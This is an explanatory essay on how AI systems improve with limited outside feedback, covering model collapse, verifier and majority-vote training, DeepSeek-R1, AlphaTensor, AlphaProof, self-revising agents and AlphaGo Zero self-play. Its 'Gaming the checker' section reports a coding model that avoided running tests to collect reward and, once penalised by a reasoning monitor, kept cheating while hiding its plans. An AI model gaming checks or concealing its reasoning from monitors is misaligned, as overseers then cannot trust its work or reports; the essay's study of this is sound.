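In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when the supply of human text stops and a model has only its own writing to learn from. They trained a small, 125-million-parameter language model on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote an artificial collection of the same size by continuing passages from the original, and the next model learned from that. They repeated this over several generations and measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between.

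Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when no original text remained in the training data. The damage was minor when a random tenth of the original articles stayed in each generation's training data. The decline was easier to see in the text than in the perplexity scores. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse.

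A toy example shows why it happens even when every step is statistically sensible. Suppose the model is a bell curve, with a mean and a variance. In each round it produces 100 numbers and is replaced by the bell curve that makes those numbers most probable, which is called the maximum likelihood fit. The new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this average is too small, and expected variance falls to 99/100 of its previous value each round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99^100 of its starting value, or about 37 percent.

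That figure is an average over many chains of models, and a few chains with unusually high variance pull it up. In a typical chain, only about 13 percent of the original variance is left. The mean also drifts by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, with no outside data to correct it. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance would remove the bias in each round, but the variance in a typical chain would still shrink to about 37 percent of its original value. This happens because random rises and falls multiply, so a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the starting value.

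Rare things vanish first. Something with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90 percent chance of not appearing among 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that only counts its samples will never produce it again. Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million numbers per round, it would take about a million rounds for the bell curve to lose as much expected variance.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that Shumailov's main setup is unrealistic because it discards the old data, whereas new text on the internet is added to the old. They compared two policies in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each round's output replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, which we can call one unit, so 100 rounds add 100 units. If the output is added to the earlier data, the new material makes up only 1/t of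 the data in round t and adds 1/t² units of error. The total added error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units. In experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules, models collapsed when the data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed later in 2024, again in a regression model, that adding more data can stop helping if even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic. Unlike the damage Shumailov described, this can happen without models getting worse from one generation to the next. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the catastrophic versions depend on conditions that developers can easily avoid. Both groups can be right, but even the optimistic result only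 limits the damage. To improve, a system also has to favor some of its outputs over others.

### When judging is easier than producing

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Multiplying two prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from a large product can take a very long time. If a language model is better at judging answers than writing them, it can write many, keep the ones it rates highly, and train on those.

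Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it approves 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Half of all its answers pass the review, and 64 percent of those are right. In *Mind the Gap*, Yuda Song and colleagues (2024) call this 24-point increase in accuracy the generation-verification gap, and they measured it across several families of models. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gap tended to grow with pretraining compute. There was hardly any gap on factual trivia, which makes sense because recognising the right date of a battle requires much the same knowledge as recalling it.

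If the reviewer stayed equally good, a second round would lift the model from 64 to about 83 percent. But Song and colleagues found that the gap closed after two or three rounds, probably because the first round removes the mistakes the model can detect and leaves mostly those it can't. The models' answers also became less varied. Given one or a few attempts at a problem, the models were more likely than before to solve it, but given many attempts, they were less likely than before to solve it at least once.

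Audrey Huang and colleagues gave a theoretical account of the same process in 2024, calling it "sharpening". A model can often produce a better answer than the one it gives, and it could find that answer by generating many and choosing the best by its own standard, such as the probability it assigns to each. Doing this for every question takes a lot of computation. Training the model on the chosen answers changes its parameters so that one attempt is usually enough. The number of attempts needed during training depends on how often the original model produces the good answer. If that is once in a thousand attempts, training needs thousands of attempts per question, and if it is practically never, the method doesn't work.

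Models can also criticise and rewrite their own answers without further training. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews research on this and finds that improvement levels off early here too. One method stopped improving answers after a few revisions. In another study, models with no outside indication of the right answer often made their reasoning worse by revising it.

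### Majority vote as a reward

Training can reward a model's most common answer instead of relying on the model to judge its answers. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), by Yuxin Zuo and colleagues (2025), tested this on mathematics problems. The model wrote dozens of solutions to each problem, and every solution that reached the most common final answer received a reward. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from about 13 percent to 40 percent on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. It trained on those 30 problems but was not given the correct answers.

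The mechanism resembles the vote among chess players, except that the votes are one model's repeated attempts at a problem. If 40 percent of the attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10 percent, training pushes the right answer's share towards 100 percent. If a wrong answer leads the right one by 40 percent to 30, training eliminates the right one. Over many problems, this should raise the model's accuracy to the share of problems on which its first vote was correct. Zuo and colleagues' models went beyond that, presumably because practice on some problems helped with others. Zuo and colleagues also point out that using a wrong answer as the key does less harm than one might expect. When a model's answers are widely scattered, most of them are wrong and also differ from the key, so they correctly receive no reward.

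Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues ran this kind of training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At first it worked about as well as training with the true answers. After enough steps on a harder set of problems, accuracy suddenly collapsed, while agreement among each model's answers to the same question approached 100 percent. The models had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which earns the full reward every time. Stopping early avoided the collapse, and taking the votes from an earlier, fixed version of the model helped delay it.

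A majority vote among a model's own answers counts as feedback only if agreement indicates correctness. At the start of training it does, at least for problems the model half understands. Training on the vote weakens that connection, because the model can raise agreement without being right more often. By the end, the vote no longer provides any information about the quality of the answers. An answer key doesn't degrade in this way, because the model's answers can't change it.

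### Can a closed system create information?

The failures so far might seem to follow from a general law. Let W be the world, X the text that people have collected from it, and Y anything that a model computes from X. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(Y; W) measures how much Y reveals about W. Processing can lose information about the world but can't add any. A model that trains on its own output would therefore seem to be wasting its time.

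Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that information theory of this kind assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know the best move in every chess position as soon as it knew the rules. Real players and computers have to work it out, and what they learn by doing so is useful. AlphaZero, for example, learned from the rules and its own games, and ended up with megabytes of chess knowledge in its parameters, although a short description of the rules and the training method would in principle be enough to regenerate all of it.

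To measure what a limited observer can learn, Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that can assign a probability to the data X within a time limit T. They take the one, P*, that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E here means an average. The second part is the number of bits needed, on average, to write down the data with the program's help. They call the length of P* the data's epiplexity. It counts the structure that the observer can find, while the second part counts what still looks random to it. A long list of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it as well as any other can. So does the sequence 010101…, for which a very short program predicts everything.

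Computation alone can increase epiplexity, the amount of structure a model with limited computing power can learn from data. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained a language model to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row after 48 steps. One rule produced a repetitive pattern, which the model soon mastered while learning little. Another produced what looked like noise, and the model made no progress. With a third, the model kept improving slowly and learned a good deal of structure. All three rules are equally short, so whether self-made data is worth training on depends on the kind of computation that produced it.

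The order of the data also affects what a model learns. When the researchers gave a model the final position of a chess game before the moves, the data was harder to predict than in the usual order, but the model extracted more structure from it. An observer with unlimited computing power would get the same information from either order.

This answers the objection that self-training is impossible, but Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness for any particular task. A model could, for example, train only on cellular automata. The theorem also still holds for what it covers. Computation can make the consequences of X easier to use, but Y still contains no more information about W than X did.

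Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, build this distinction into the scaling formula by splitting its data term in two:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D_c^b + C/D_u^g

D_c is the amount of "contingent" information, the facts and symbols of a particular world. D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, found in many kinds of data. Their very small models became better at predicting real text and images after training only on the output of self-generated programs, which suggests that computation can increase D_u. But D_c stayed at zero, so part of the loss could not fall. The split is an interpretation of their results, and they haven't measured D_c and D_u separately.

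How much this limits a closed system depends on the subject. In mathematics, nearly everything of interest follows from axioms that fit on a page, so a system with a proof checker could in principle keep learning for a very long time without new data. But a model can work out from existing text whether a drug lowers blood pressure only if the text contains enough evidence to settle it. Otherwise, someone has to give the drug to patients and measure their blood pressure.

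## Is an automatic checker enough, with no other agent?

Mathematics and programming are good areas for testing whether feedback has to come from another agent, because a simple program can check the work. The program can compare a final answer with an answer key or run code on test cases. It doesn't adapt to the learner or try to defeat it, so it provides feedback without being another agent.

### How a checked answer changes a model

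Much of this training uses a recipe called group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. As in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the difference by the spread of the rewards to get the answer's advantage:

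A = (r − mean) / spread

Here r is the answer's reward, usually 1 or 0, and the spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The recipe also limits how much one training step can change the model, and penalises the model if it moves too far from an earlier version.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the spread is 0.433, so each right answer gets 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Dividing by the spread gives more weight to rare successes. A single right answer among 8 gets +2.65, while seven right answers get +0.38 each. If a share p of the answers is right, the group's total push towards right answers is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the model solves the problem half the time.

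The model still learns only from mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. The chance that a group of 8 answers is mixed is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8, where p is now the model's success rate on the problem. At a success rate of 25 percent, 90 percent of groups are mixed, compared with fewer than 8 percent at a success rate of 1 or 99 percent.

The model learns almost nothing from a fixed set of problems while they are too hard for it or once it has solved them. Some researchers have a second model propose new ones, but a long enough list of problems would also work.

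### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's researchers applied the recipe on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They started with a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question, and programs marked them using answer keys and code tests. The reward also depended on whether the model put its reasoning in the required place.

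Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking a majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The answers also became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

R1-Zero had no opponent, partner or teacher during this stage, so a model can improve a great deal with only a checker. But people had supplied a lot beforehand, including 26,000 mathematics problems with reference answers and 17,000 programming-contest questions with tests in DeepSeek's training collection. The pretraining text also contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, which the researchers say allowed the model to produce plausible attempts for the reward to select from. Some web pages in that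 text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from another AI.

R1-Zero improved mainly on what the checker could mark. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, which the reward did nothing to discourage. Further training for the final R1 model included examples that people had edited and a reward model based on another language model's judgements. R1's AIME score was 79.8 percent, only slightly higher than R1-Zero's. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The extra judgement helped much more on tasks that had no automatic checker.

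### Does the training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether gains like R1-Zero's reflect new abilities or only greater reliability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for greater reliability in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared several models before and after this kind of training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

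One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. But *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues that counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct and that concluded the training does expand reasoning ability.

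The advantage formula suggests why training might make a model lose some of its abilities. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of its groups of 8 attempts contain no right answer. In those groups, nothing reinforces the rare solution, while training on other problems keeps changing the same parameters. Yue and colleagues found that 32 attempts per problem preserved slightly more of the model's range than 8. With the 512 attempts used in *BroRL*, fewer than 1 percent of groups would contain no right answer.

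Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning needs longer training and more varied tasks. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model nearly always solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In mathematics, where the original was already strong, the trained model did only slightly better or even worse when both had many attempts.

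Clearer evidence comes from puzzles of a kind the model could hardly have seen before. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted a computer game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with pass-or-fail rewards made no progress, as the formula predicts.

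The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress soon stalled again, but by then complete solutions were just common enough for pass-or-fail training to work. After the researchers switched back to it, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100 percent.

The original model failed in all 12,800 attempts, which suggests that its success rate averaged less than about 1 in 4,000. The rate may not have been zero, so one could still describe the result as making an existing ability reliable. But for practical purposes the model gained a new ability, using a more informative checker and no other agent.

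Published models usually show smaller gains. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 of them with the models they started from and separated three sources of improvement: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the original model couldn't. For example, a model that finishes 60 percent of its answers and gets 80 percent of those right scores 48 percent. If it learns to finish 90 percent and still gets 80 percent of those right, it scores 72 percent without reasoning any better.

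Under tight limits, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change in scores. When the original models had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets, even though eight failures by the original model were enough for Yang to count a problem as new. For a later version of the ProRL model, finishing explained the whole gain in physics. These results may not apply to less developed models, because all 20 started from models that already reasoned at length.

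In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 grade-school problems wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before training, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another experiment, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent. The researchers consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

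The disagreement is partly about what should count as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create abilities by improving simpler steps the model can already perform. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in a million will succeed. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, about 12 percent of attempts will succeed.

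*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that training mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This helps explain how both sides can have good evidence.

Models need another source of progress on problems beyond that edge. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then tried three rounds of a different method. In each round, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to them, and resumed reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models.

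That result is better evidence that a learner sometimes needs new data than that it needs another agent. The teacher only wrote solutions, and a textbook with suitable ones might have worked as well.

### Searching with a tool

An environment that responds while the model is working can also provide new information without being an agent. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches, with the second query depending on the first result, so more attempts at a single search would not help. For example, the model has to find out who directed a film before it can search for the director's nationality.

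With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of interaction in each attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original had missed, and missed one that the original had solved. This is weak evidence, because on mathematics problems not used in training, the trained model gained three and lost three.

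The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Another copy of the model, trained on expert examples for the same 200 training problems, solved only 73 questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that copy couldn't, and failed on one that the copy solved. Practising with the tool and receiving a score seems to have taught the model something that the examples didn't.

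*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can extend what such agents can do, mainly because they get better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from mistakes. The advantage shrank or reversed when the agents were allowed fewer interactions.

### Discovering algorithms and proofs

The strongest counterexamples are systems that made new discoveries. AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers that much of modern computing depends on. The ordinary method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. Applied twice, his method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices in 49 multiplications instead of 64.

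Fawzi and colleagues turned the search into a game for one player. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers, T, that represents the multiplication task. A method with R multiplications corresponds to a way of writing T as a sum of R simple arrays:

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

Each u, v and w is a list of numbers, and ⊗ combines three lists into an array by multiplying their entries. On each move, the player subtracts one such array from the board and loses a point. The player wins when only zeros remain. The method with the fewest multiplications therefore gets the best score, and the checker only has to do arithmetic.

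AlphaTensor used a neural network to guide its search, much as AlphaZero does in chess, and trained on the results of its own games. A program also created practice puzzles by adding up random simple arrays, so a solution to each puzzle was known in advance. This provided new problems without another learner.

Without an opponent, AlphaTensor beat the best published methods for multiplying matrices of some sizes. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices in 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the multiplications needed for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76. Its solutions were not always the best possible. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from its method for one type of 5-by-5 multiplication and reduced the number of multiplications from 96 to 95.

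AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for computer programs instead of moves. A user supplies an initial program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program runs each new version, and the system keeps good and varied versions as starting points for further changes. When the researchers made the system always restart from the initial program, the results were worse.

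The system found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about 75 percent and improved on it for about 20 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve uses more than one language model, so it isn't strictly a lone learner, but the models do not compete or criticise each other's work. It improves programs through variation and selection. The candidate programs compete only for a place in the archive, and there is no arms race because a better candidate does not make the task harder for the rest. The language models' parameters stay fixed during the search, so only the stock of programs improves.

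AlphaProof, by Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind, trains its model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A language model translated about a million mathematics problems into roughly 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful, since Lean can still check a proof of the resulting statement.

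In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2025. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained on many variations of them written by a language model and needed up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

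People supplied the problem and the scoring method in all three cases. AlphaTensor's network started without human text or known multiplication methods, but researchers had turned the algebra problem into a game. AlphaEvolve depends on pretrained language models and a user who can write a scoring program. AlphaProof was pretrained on code and mathematics, learned from proofs people had written in Lean, and relied on experts to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean.

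Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that self-improvement has been strongest near the top. They also point out that deciding what is worth checking is a separate problem, which a better checker does not solve. Other agents might help with that decision, but these systems succeeded with goals that people had set in advance.

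### Agents that revise themselves

An AI agent can also try to improve itself without an outside score. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) started with a 27-billion-parameter language model and a simple harness, the code that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. In each of up to ten three-hour rounds, the agent could rewrite the harness, train the model or do both. A separate controller checked that the revised agent worked, but did not require it to be better. Each accepted revision carried out the next round.

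In four runs, the agent received no benchmark name or score. In one of these it was told simply to improve, and in the other three it was told to improve its reasoning, its use of tools or its knowledge, one each. In three other runs, the agent had a named benchmark and could request feedback on it. The table gives the final scores in percent. For each run with feedback, it includes only the target benchmark.

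| Run | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| General improvement | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Use of tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| Target benchmark with feedback | – | 60.0 | 18.0 | 65.6 |

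Of the 16 scores from the runs without benchmark feedback, eight rose, seven fell and one stayed the same. In the knowledge run, revising the harness raised the score on factual questions from 82 to 85 percent. The revised agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88 percent. But its score on science questions ended 12.2 points lower than it started.

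Benchmark feedback gave no consistent advantage, and it doesn't guarantee progress if the agent can adopt a worse version of itself. The runs with feedback did better on mathematics and computer tasks than the corresponding reasoning and tool-use runs. But on factual questions, the agent with feedback finished 16.4 points below its starting score on the benchmark it was trying to improve.

These results do not show that an agent can do without feedback. Even when the benchmark was hidden, the agent could run code, build its own tests and examine its failures. Qu and colleagues also report only one run for each condition, so some differences may be due to chance. A gain of 3.3 points in mathematics is only three more right answers in 90 attempts. The best mathematics score came from the run whose goal was better tool use, which is another reason for caution.

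The researchers also tried two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, as outside teachers that revised the agent. Neither was consistently better at this than the agent itself. In the knowledge runs, Sol's version scored 86.6 percent on factual questions and Astra's scored 82.0, compared with 88.0 for the self-revising agent. But Sol stopped after 1.2 hours and Astra after 4.9, while the agent worked on itself for nearly 28. The comparison doesn't support the idea that another agent is necessary, but the difference in working time makes it an unfair test of how much one could help.

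### Gaming the checker

A checker can also reward the wrong behaviour. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and when it is, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness was hard to check. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them during long training.

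The advantage formula makes loopholes especially dangerous on hard problems. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail without cheating, and the eighth passes by exploiting a loophole in the checker. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, just as a real solution would. Because it is the only attempt in the group that succeeds, the model learns to cheat on the problems it can't yet solve.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a case of this in a coding model they were training. The model was supposed to write programs that passed a set of tests, but it found ways to avoid running the tests and still get the reward. In some training environments, this became its usual behaviour.

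A second language model, used as a monitor, could often detect the cheating by reading the coding model's reasoning. The researchers then penalised the coding model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough training, the coding model still cheated but stopped revealing its plans in its reasoning. Although the monitor was another agent, its judgement stayed fixed while the coding model adapted, so the coding model learned to exploit it as it had other checkers.

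## What does playing against copies of oneself teach?

In self-play, a program plays against itself or a recent version of itself, so its opponent improves along with it and can't fall behind the way OpenAI's fixed monitor can.

The copy is also about as good as the learner, which makes the result of each game informative. If a player wins with probability p, finding out who won provides on average

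H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. An even game provides one bit. A game that the player wins 99 percent of the time provides 0.08 bits, so it takes about 12 such games to provide as much information as one even game. Leibo and colleagues add that a learner playing itself learns to exploit its own errors, which gives it a reason to correct them.

The drawback is that the score no longer shows progress. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *GameSmith* that in a zero-sum game, the average result over both sides is always zero. A program therefore wins half its games against itself whether it improves enormously or learns nothing. Measuring its progress requires opponents from outside the training.

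### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from human games and then practised against themselves. One of them beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play.

Its neural network takes a board position and its recent history as input. It produces a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to run a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest

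Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

at every step. Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, N(a) is the number of simulations that tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages for the moves that led there.

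The program then plays one of the moves that the search visited most. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which the program records as z = 1 or z = −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here π(a) is the search's probability for move a, based on how many simulations tried it. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner, and the second teaches it to predict the result of the search.

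Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the positions after it look so good that the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations there. The network is then trained toward a probability of 50 percent for that move. Next time, the search will try the move sooner and can spend its simulations looking further ahead. In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the program as "its own teacher".

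After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. It began generating the training games only if it won more than 55 percent, which a network of equal strength would do by luck about 2 percent of the time. The program also avoided KnightCap's problem of playing nearly the same game over and over. It chose each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each option, and added noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search.

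The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and had some hand-designed features. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

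AlphaGo Zero played only against itself until researchers measured its strength. But people wrote the learning method and tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run. Silver and colleagues also included AlphaGo's matches against human players when they calculated the ratings, because ratings based only on games among AlphaGo versions came out unrealistically high.

The loop also worked in games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used a similar method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, reports that AlphaZero was nonetheless stronger than the other programs in all three games. In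 Go, it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, even though it did not use the symmetries of the board.

### The same network trained on human games

To compare self-play with human teaching, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games that people had played on an internet Go server. This network predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a set of professional games, while the network from the three-day self-play run predicted 49.0 percent. But when each network guided a search, the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

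The network trained on human games imitated people better than the self-play program did, but it played Go worse. Some of the self-play program's choices simply differed from those of human players. It discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It learned late in training to handle "ladders", which are long capturing sequences that human beginners study early on.

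It is less clear which network was better at predicting who would win. Silver and colleagues write that the network trained on human games predicted the results of professional games better, but in their table its error is larger, at 0.207 against 0.177 for the network trained by self-play.

The experiment shows that learning Go doesn't require human examples. It doesn't isolate the benefit of having a copy as an opponent, because one network learned from moves people had chosen and the other from moves a search had already improved. The human games were also a fixed collection, while self-play kept producing new and better games.

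### Rules, search and opponent

AlphaGo Zero needed the rules of Go to determine who had won and to work out, during its search, what the board would look like after each move. In 2020, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described MuZero, which didn't need the rules for the second purpose. It learned its own model for looking ahead and played Go, chess and shogi at least about as well as AlphaZero. But MuZero still received the result of every game, so it still depended on the rules for feedback.

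Search made the program play much better. With it, the 40-day program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network choosing moves without looking ahead was rated 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo. These ratings show how much search helps during a game, but its contribution to training is harder to measure. Earlier Go programs that learned from self-play without this kind of search reached only a weak amateur level, but their networks were also much simpler.

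The network's design accounted for part of the difference. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on one fixed set of self-play games, so all four learned from the same opponents. Switching to a more modern type of network raised the rating by more than 600 points, and using a single network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions added about 600 more.

Nobody tested AlphaGo Zero without an opponent, and in Go that would leave only the trivial puzzle of surrounding an empty board. AlphaTensor comes closest to such a test. It kept the network, the search and a fixed scoring rule, but played alone, and it still found new ways to multiply matrices. Search and scoring can therefore drive improvement without an opponent if the task is hard enough. In Go, the copy served to make the task hard and keep it hard as the system improved.

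### Hide-and-seek

Go is a deep game in itself. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition could produce complicated behaviour in a very simple game, hide-and-seek. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each round. Neither side was rewarded for touching objects.

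At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders began to barricade themselves behind boxes, which they could lock in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use a ramp to jump over the barricade. Only about 10 million rounds later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

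The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. But after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers found a quirk of the simulator. They brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and moved it while standing on top, "surfing" to the hiders' shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

This is the kind of arms race that Leibo and colleagues described, but it depended on more than opponents. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the layout less from round to round, and agents trained with much smaller batches of experience never reached the stage of locking the ramps. The race also ended, and Baker and colleagues say this world probably doesn't contain a seventh strategy.

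The researchers also trained agents without opponents, using a curiosity reward that was larger for situations the agents had seldom encountered. When the reward depended only on where the boxes were on the floor, the agents explored and moved boxes a lot. When it also depended on each box's rotation and speed, they moved much less and hardly disturbed the boxes. A likely reason is that a slightly turned box then counts as new, so an agent can earn the reward without doing anything interesting. A more sophisticated curiosity reward did only slightly better.

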